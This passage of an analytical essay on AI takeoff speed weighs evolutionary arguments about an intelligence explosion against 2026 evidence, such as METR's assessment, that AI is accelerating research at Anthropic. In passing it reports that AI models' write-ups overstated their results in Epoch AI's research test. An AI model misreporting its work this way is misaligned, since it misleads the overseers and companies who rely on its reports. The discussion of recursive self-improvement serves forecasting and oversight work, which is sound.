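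He also argues that extra thinking remained useful as hominid brains grew. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would add little to an animal's chances, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, much as people may buy more lighting when electricity gets cheaper, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

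The third conclusion is that later improvements did not take far longer than earlier ones. In Yudkowsky's illustration, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, an early human, and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

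One objection is that nobody knows whether the two steps were the same size. Competition among hominids may also have come to depend more on brains, which would have increased the amount of selection for intelligence per year. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but the formulas limit how far returns could have fallen. A mutation with an advantage of only 0.1 percent has one chance in 500 of spreading, and in a population of half a million it would take about 26,000 generations, or half a million years, to do so. If all the available improvements had become that weak, hominid intelligence would have almost stopped evolving.

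This argument sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of each mutation, which may differ from the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if hominids preferred the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer than rivals could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Brain size may also have stopped increasing, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today.

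He also argues, less convincingly, that if returns had diminished, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. But as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and have taken over the niche in which a rival might have evolved. The absence of a close competitor may show only that humans occupied that niche first.

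Yudkowsky extends the argument from fossils to an intelligence explosion by supposing that the mind being improved does the improving. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside the mind and produced steady gains, whereas a mind that could redesign itself would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent. He expects such a mind either to get stuck, because it is too weak to make improvements that matter, or to start growing very fast, with only a narrow range between.

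The fossil record isn't enough to support that conclusion. If each unit of selection adds the same amount of intelligence, the loop produces only steady doublings, the borderline case in which *r* equals 1. For the doublings to speed up, each unit of effort has to add more than the one before. Yudkowsky reads the growth of hominid brains as steady or slightly accelerating, but he allows that stronger selection could explain all the acceleration. So on his own reading, the record supports only the borderline case. Steady doubling could still be very fast, but fossils don't show how long a doubling would take for AI.

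Yudkowsky extends the argument for a short window from evolution to engineers. He imagines that people take eighty years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first stage and less than two million over the second. He sees no evidence that engineers would find the first stage far easier than evolution did but the second only a little easier. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so someone who could build the shared part should not have much trouble with the rest.

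He even suggests that the threshold could lie below human level. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced humans, so an AI system with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, a special talent for programming and very high speed might be able to improve itself.

Developers, however, did not build an artificial chimpanzee and then add the last few features. Language models learned to write and program while lacking much of what an ape can do. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this in a footnote, where he says that if AI did get stuck between *erectus* and *sapiens*, he would conclude that engineers had matched *erectus* on most problems without building anything like it. In that case, the short distance between the two species is a poor guide to how far AI still has to go.

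### One stage of evolution in different units

*Superintelligence* compared the human range with a single point on a long scale, and *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* adds evolutionary times to that scale. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. The essay therefore calls it ridiculous to suppose that AI would take fifteen years to go from rat level to chimpanzee level and then thirty-five to reach an average human. At evolution's ratio of ten to one, the second stage would take a year and a half.

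The calculation uses years to measure difficulty. To see how much this matters, suppose that AI research takes 70 years to get from nothing to the level of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. The table compares the evolution from that ancestor to modern humans with everything since complex animals appeared about 550 million years ago. It assumes that engineers divide their effort between the two stages in the same proportion as evolution did.

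| Unit | Before the split from chimpanzees | After the split | Implied time for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 544 million | 6 million | 9 months |
| Generations (low count) | 10⁸ | 300,000 | 11 weeks |
| Generations (high count) | 10¹¹ | 300,000 | Under 2 hours |
| Computation in all animals, in neuron-years | 5.4 × 10³³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 seconds |
| Computation in one line of ancestors, in neuron-years | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 years |

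The generation counts before the split come from Yudkowsky, and the count after it assumes 20 years per generation. The high count is hard to believe because it implies a new generation every two days. A neuron-year is one neuron working for a year. Converting neurons into operations would multiply both columns by the same amount, which Shulman and Bostrom estimate at about 1,000 operations a second for a very simple model of a neuron. The fourth row uses their figures of 10²⁵ neurons in the animal world and fewer than 10¹⁸ in all the humans alive before farming. The last row follows a single ancestor at a time, with invented averages of one billion neurons per brain before the split and fifty billion after it.

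The two measures of computation differ so much because nearly all the neurons counted before the split in the fourth row belonged to animals that were not human ancestors. When those animals are left out, the last six million years seem to have taken a lot of computation, because the brains were so much larger. Similarly, in AI, each attempt at a better model tends to take more computation than the one before.

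Even the 39-year figure depends on a steady rate of effort. If the total computing power that people had put into AI quadrupled every year, the last stage would require that total to grow by 55 percent from its level after the first 70 years, which would take about four months. The same six million years of evolution can therefore suggest a window of seconds, months or decades. The claim that evolution covered the distance quickly depends on measuring the distance in years, and nobody has shown that years are the right unit.

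Shulman and Bostrom used their neuron counts to ask whether engineers could produce intelligence by re-running evolution on a computer. They found that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take more computing power than a century of Moore's law (the historical rate at which chips improved) could supply, unless engineers avoided most of evolution's waste. AI developers have since produced models that do research mathematics without simulating evolution. The developers must have found shortcuts past nearly everything evolution did, and we have no reason to expect these shortcuts to preserve the proportions between its stages.

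### What selection favoured

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the leap from chimpanzees to humans looks sudden because selection had not been favouring the abilities that made it possible. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building on what earlier chimpanzees knew. Simple changes to its brain might have made it much better at all of these, but selection would have done little to spread those changes. Once such abilities began to help, selection for them could have increased quickly.

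Christiano thought the pressure was weak even then, because knowledge passed down the generations is enormously valuable to a group, but the individual who teaches it may gain almost nothing. AI companies, in contrast, try to make useful systems from the beginning. They should make easy improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did among apes.

Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 debate that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear plant because they aren't general enough to master so many unfamiliar subjects. Humans can, although natural selection shaped their brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. Selection adds genes gradually, and relatively few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring many abilities at once. AI researchers might come across a similar change, whatever they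 were trying to improve.

Under Christiano's explanation, such a change could exist, but developers who wanted general ability would have found weaker versions of it sooner. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that developers are so thorough. For example, much of the field dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critical book, *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much those animals could gain from culture.

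Modern developers might also miss things because they don't design a model's abilities directly. They choose tasks and let training produce the abilities. If they choose tasks that are easy to score and hope for general intelligence as a by-product, they may repeat evolution's oversight. The longer an idea goes unnoticed, the bigger the jump it could cause, because more computing power will be available when someone finds it. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement.

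Culture may have an abrupt effect even if the skills it depends on improve steadily. Suppose each learner copies a technique correctly 90 percent of the time. The technique then lasts for an average of ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred, which leaves much more time for someone to improve it. A small gain in memory or attention could therefore have greatly increased what a population knew, without any change in what selection favoured.

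Language models have so far improved in visible steps, as Christiano expected. But for the reasons Ngo gives, companies might still overlook a different design like the one Byrnes expects.

### Culture and learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans began to accumulate knowledge by teaching their children.

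In Pope's estimate, a brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update to the genes. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that is about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The acceleration came from the change in what people could pass on, and individual brains could have been improving smoothly the whole time.

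AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. They don't train billions of networks for a lifetime each, delete them all and keep only a slight adjustment to the design. Pope concludes that AI training already exploits the advantage that culture gave humans, so the human leap is no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. He also argues, on related grounds, against using evolution to predict alignment failures.

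In 2013, Yudkowsky had considered the possibility of such a one-time gain. He granted that language and large populations deserve part of the credit for what humans have done, which leaves less for better brains. But he thought that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, because culture only helps a species whose brains are able to use it.

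He also doubted that humans have gained most of what sharing knowledge can offer. People pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing, and each child has to start learning again. Copies of an AI system could transfer complete skills, so humans might have come only 1 percent of the way from the point where knowledge starts to accumulate to the full benefit of sharing it. He acknowledged, however, that starting to accumulate a little knowledge may matter far more than later accumulating a lot.

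Pope's account of training allows for a smaller jump of this kind. A model keeps what it learned in training, but what one copy works out during a job may be lost unless the developer saves it and uses it later. If millions of copies pooled everything they discovered at work, they would remove a bottleneck somewhat like the one that human culture removed. The gain would probably be smaller, because developers already save some of this material and researchers already publish results.

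Pope thinks takeoff could still be fast if AI systems did AI research, or if they gathered new data for their own training much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before. His argument is therefore a reason to set evolution aside and study AI research directly, as the economic models do.

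### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolution may also give a misleading impression of how easy intelligence is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces a species as intelligent as humans. Members of that species would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as they would if nearly every planet with life produced such a species. Humans therefore cannot tell from their own evolution alone how rare such success is.

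Philosophers disagree about how to reason about this. Some think people should favour theories on which there are many observers like themselves. This makes the theory that intelligence evolves easily so much more probable that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Others think people should reason as if they were a random member of the observers who exist, all of whom come from planets where evolution produced intelligence. On this second view, judging how easily intelligence evolves requires evidence beyond what evolution's success on Earth already guarantees.

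Shulman and Bostrom find evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve in animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became intelligent on separate branches too. Humans would be here to ask the question even if none of these animals existed, so their existence is evidence that the steps from a simple nervous system to a clever animal are not extraordinarily difficult. They provide less evidence about the step from a clever animal to a human, which has no other example, and their brains might work in ways that could never scale up to human intelligence.

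Timing helps with that last step. Suppose many burglars each have one hour to open a series of locks, and several of the locks usually take much longer than an hour. Nearly all the burglars fail. The few who succeed spend about the same time on each hard lock, on average, even if one lock is a thousand times harder than another, because only burglars who were lucky with every lock finish in time. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over life's history of about four billion years. The six million years since the split from chimpanzees are only 0.15 percent of that history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one very improbable step happened in that period. Yudkowsky thinks the period was so short that it probably contained none.

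The selection effect therefore weakens the claim that human-level AI must be achievable more than it weakens the claim that the final stage was short. By 2026 the first claim mattered less, since developers had working AI systems to judge by. A step that was improbable for evolution may be easy for engineers, as the wheel was. The reverse is also possible, so AI developers could meet hard steps even if recent evolution had none.

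### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The history of AI provides a more direct test of whether the human range is narrow. In chess, the program Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later. The gap was about as long in draughts, where Arthur Samuel's program beat a capable amateur in 1962 and the program Chinook won a world title against human players in 1994.

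Go programs improved faster, going from weaker than children to stronger than any human in eighteen years, according to *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*. The last part, from never having beaten a professional to defeating the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, took six months. The same progress through the human range can therefore look slow or fast, depending on where one starts measuring.

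AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In 2021 language models got many grade-school word problems wrong. In 2025 the best models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. Patel notes that by late 2026 GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

These times are for whole fields, which had to invent their methods along the way. Once a method exists, a single training run can cross the range much faster. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It began by playing at random, and within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Researchers had years before 2016 to study Go programs of average human strength, but AlphaGo Zero was at that level only briefly during its training run.

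Byrnes claims that imitating human text keeps models from going far beyond human knowledge, but human examples do not limit a system that can try something and reliably find out whether it worked. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best Go players by learning from games against itself, and AI models have solved mathematical problems that no human had solved. Evolution provides no evidence about Byrnes's claim, because natural selection had no examples to imitate.

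AI research only partly meets that condition. A game of Go ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games cheaply and can also check formal proofs. But to learn whether a new training method is better, researchers may need to run an expensive experiment for weeks, and the result may not hold for a larger model. AI systems could therefore take longer to cross the human range in AI research than in mathematics, even with similar reasoning ability.

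A Go program that beats every human does not design the next Go program, so the games show how fast AI can improve at a task while people do the research, but not whether progress would accelerate once AI took over the research.

AI research also consists of many tasks, which AI may master at different times. Suppose there are ten, that AI needs only two years to go from weak to best human performance on each, and that it starts on a new one every year. It would need eleven years to master them all, and for most of that time it would be a very useful assistant that still couldn't do the whole job. But if the last few tasks all depend on one missing ability, AI could master them almost together, much as Yudkowsky thinks the ancestors of humans gained many abilities through a few changes to the brain.

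## How close AI systems were to the threshold in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was speeding up progress at at least one leading company, but nobody had shown that the acceleration could sustain itself. Outsiders can judge how close AI is to the threshold by measuring how fast a company's models improve, or by grading a model's work on an AI research task. The measurements suggest that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. AI could do much of a researcher's work, judging by the graded tests, and still fail to invent a good new training method.

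### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try them itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations.

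METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

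METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that something other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

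Readers can't check the most important parts of this reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster.

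*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the findings outsiders would most want to examine, but the analysis behind it is redacted.

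### Other explanations for the faster progress

A graph of the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at about the same pace before and after. Such a jump might come from one larger model, without AI having helped with the research. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models' scores don't fit this pattern, and that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

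A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. LessWrong forum commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this matched the data quite well. If so, AI may still be accelerating research, but by less than METR's headline figure suggests.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more basic challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. The best models across all companies began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and nobody credited it to AI coding assistants, which were still poor. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement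 also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

The research group Epoch AI found some support for the first half of this argument. Three of the four measures of AI progress it studied had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

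METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it also thinks other causes contributed to the change in late 2025. They differ over why progress was still fast a year later. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions, so the public evidence can't settle the matter. Data from OpenAI would help, because its researchers also use powerful coding agents. If such agents were the main cause of the fast progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should by now show a second acceleration.

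### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this labour uplift at around 10x. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so any extra progress has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double. If they used to supply two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gets a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the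 range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and lie on the borderline between complements and substitutes, so output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup.

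Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, so AI has to add more and more to hold the new pace. Suppose progress at the old pace required 50 percent more labour every year, and hiring supplied it. At twice that pace, the labour required would grow by 125 percent a year. AI would have to make up the difference, so an uplift of 8 would have to rise to almost 10 within six months. Cotra settles on roughly 10 for late 2026, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

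Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world, with meetings, reading and thinking all sped up equally. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result is very sensitive to METR's starting figure. The table shows the results of Cotra's first two steps for several starting figures, without the allowance for harder ideas.

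| Overall pace compared with before | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 times | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 times | 16 | 25 |

METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3, so the uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25. The row for 1.7 may be the most relevant. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast as before, counting only the acceleration METR attributes to AI. Even that surprised them, because less than three months earlier their most aggressive forecast had given it a less than 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026.

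The assumption about experiment compute matters as much. A 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress would need an uplift of about 4 if labour had two-thirds of the weight, but nearly 16 if it had one-third. If labour and compute were strong complements, no amount of labour would be enough. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, either the bottleneck in experiment compute is weaker than the most pessimistic models assume, or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment. Anthropic may also have increased its experiment compute faster than before. The public version of METR's findings rules out this explanation only for training compute.

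Cotra's main check is that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer for Mythos Preview was about 4x, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that even a 4x uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, without tiring and without AI. Redwood thought this very unlikely at the time.

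People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on what they are asked. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code produced instead of on opinions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must then have made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. For example, suppose coding always takes a third of a researcher's time and, in a variant of the earlier square-root model, output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher twice as productive, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as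 concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable, sets its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, a model meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra compute or other inputs. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

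AI systems may already have met the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

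In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate a lot before AI fully automated it.

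How close the models were to the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the policy's baseline was 20 percent higher than METR's, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The models would also fall short if AI alone had to double the pace, since its contribution gives only about 1.7 times the old pace.

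### Why a doubled pace may not sustain itself

Anthropic could pass its own threshold and still be well short of self-sustaining acceleration, because its models improved while it was adding people and computing power.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained about 29 index points a year after October 2025, compared with about 15 before. If the company had stopped hiring and buying chips, and its models had still gained 29 points in the first year, 40 in the second and 55 in the third, it would have crossed the threshold. If they had instead gained 29, then 24, then 20, AI would have raised the pace for a while without being able to maintain it. The two cases would have looked the same in November 2026. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2025, which fits a single step up in pace better than a pace that keeps rising, though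 a gentle curve would be hard to detect in a year of scattered data.

The staff reports allow a rough comparison with Cunningham and colleagues' condition, under which AI crosses the threshold if each new index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported uplift rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in early November. At 29 points a year, the models gained about 19 points in that time, so uplift grew by about 6 percent per point. This is well below 15 percent but close to the 7 percent required if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. The comparison assumes that Anthropic's index is interchangeable with Epoch's and that the informal estimates are accurate. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's result that uplift per point has been rising, in which case the 6 percent average understates the current rate.

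Cotra's last step also shows that AI's contribution must have kept growing to hold progress at a steady doubled pace, because ideas get harder to find. If that contribution starts to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, progress will speed up further. Cotra extrapolates from this possibility to superintelligence within a year, a forecast that depends on how long each later doubling would take.

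### What AI was doing inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

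Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude graded the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Outside evidence suggests some caution about automatic grading of code. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

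Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a full training run would not necessarily become 52 times as fast, but the results show a large improvement on the same task within a year.

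The most complete example of autonomous research is the April project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The Claude agents closed 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so even a successful project of this kind can stop short of improving the next model.

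An AI's ability to choose the next research step is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude that knew the outcome of the session preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could thus often catch a researcher's mistake, but it was far from replacing a researcher who was making good decisions.

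Other companies were moving in the same direction. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that, in a single week of September 2026, two leading AI companies had disclosed that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own work. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold, which shows how heavily its staff rely on them but not how much faster their research goes, since a company can give agents more compute without getting proportionately more from them.

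### Tests of research ability

In three experiments in 2026, AI systems worked on research problems under conditions that outsiders controlled. In one of them, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

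Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* reported a much more favourable result the same month. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts, and found that Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently. The best models' efficiency on these tasks had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, so a model on that trend would have matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months earlier.

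This finding could mean that experiment compute is less of a bottleneck. If AI can learn as much from an experiment budget 2.3 times smaller, the company effectively has 2.3 times as much experiment compute. In Cotra's square-root model, that alone would make research about 1.5 times as fast, so a smaller labour uplift would be enough to explain METR's result. It is unknown whether the gain carries over from eight tasks to the large experiments that a company runs before training a new model.

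Salvaggio cites a July experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents carried out two whole research projects. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents were older than Opus 5.5, and a few months make a considerable difference at the rate of improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

Once someone has set a task, the best models can choose informative experiments at least as well as an expert. They are worse at coming up with the idea that makes a new method work, and at recognising that a result is not good enough. Much of the daily work at an AI company is of the first kind, which would explain how AI could greatly speed up Anthropic's research and still fail Epoch AI's test. A company that relied on AI alone might run short of new methods, but nobody knows how often that would happen, because Epoch AI tried only one.

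*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. A benchmark can't show further gains once models score near 100 percent, and harder tests take longer to build and need experts to grade them.

### Why famous proofs need not carry over to AI research

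AI did far better in mathematics during the same months. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Ten days later an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes another central conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. So a general lack of originality does not explain the poor results in Epoch AI's test.

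A more likely explanation is the compute needed to find out whether an idea works. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 attempts at a proof and one is correct. A proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can pick out the correct one using little compute. Now suppose the system produces 1,000 ideas for a better training method, only one of them good, and tests them in small experiments that wrongly approve 5 percent of bad ideas. About 50 bad ideas pass along with the good one, and researchers have to test all of these in larger experiments to find it. Another 1,000 ideas would add about 50 more false leads. A company can make up for a low success rate in mathematics with more attempts, but doing this in AI research quickly uses up its compute for experiments.

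An AI system's judgement of its own work therefore matters more in AI research than in proofs that a checker can verify. A model that exaggerates the strength of a proof does little harm, because the checker will reject a wrong proof. But the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test could have led a company to spend months on a method that barely helped.

Mathematicians had also chosen the famous problems long before and stated exactly what would count as a solution, whereas AI researchers have to decide which problem is worth solving. AI is already far ahead of people in the parts of AI research that have a fixed goal and an easy, reliable test, such as making training code run faster.

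Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers, but even a theorem about matrix multiplication may not improve AI. In November OpenAI released a proof that the time needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps, so the saving is very large once n is large enough. But the exponent describes only how the time grows with n, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes that AI chips handle.

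## How long the window and the takeoff would last

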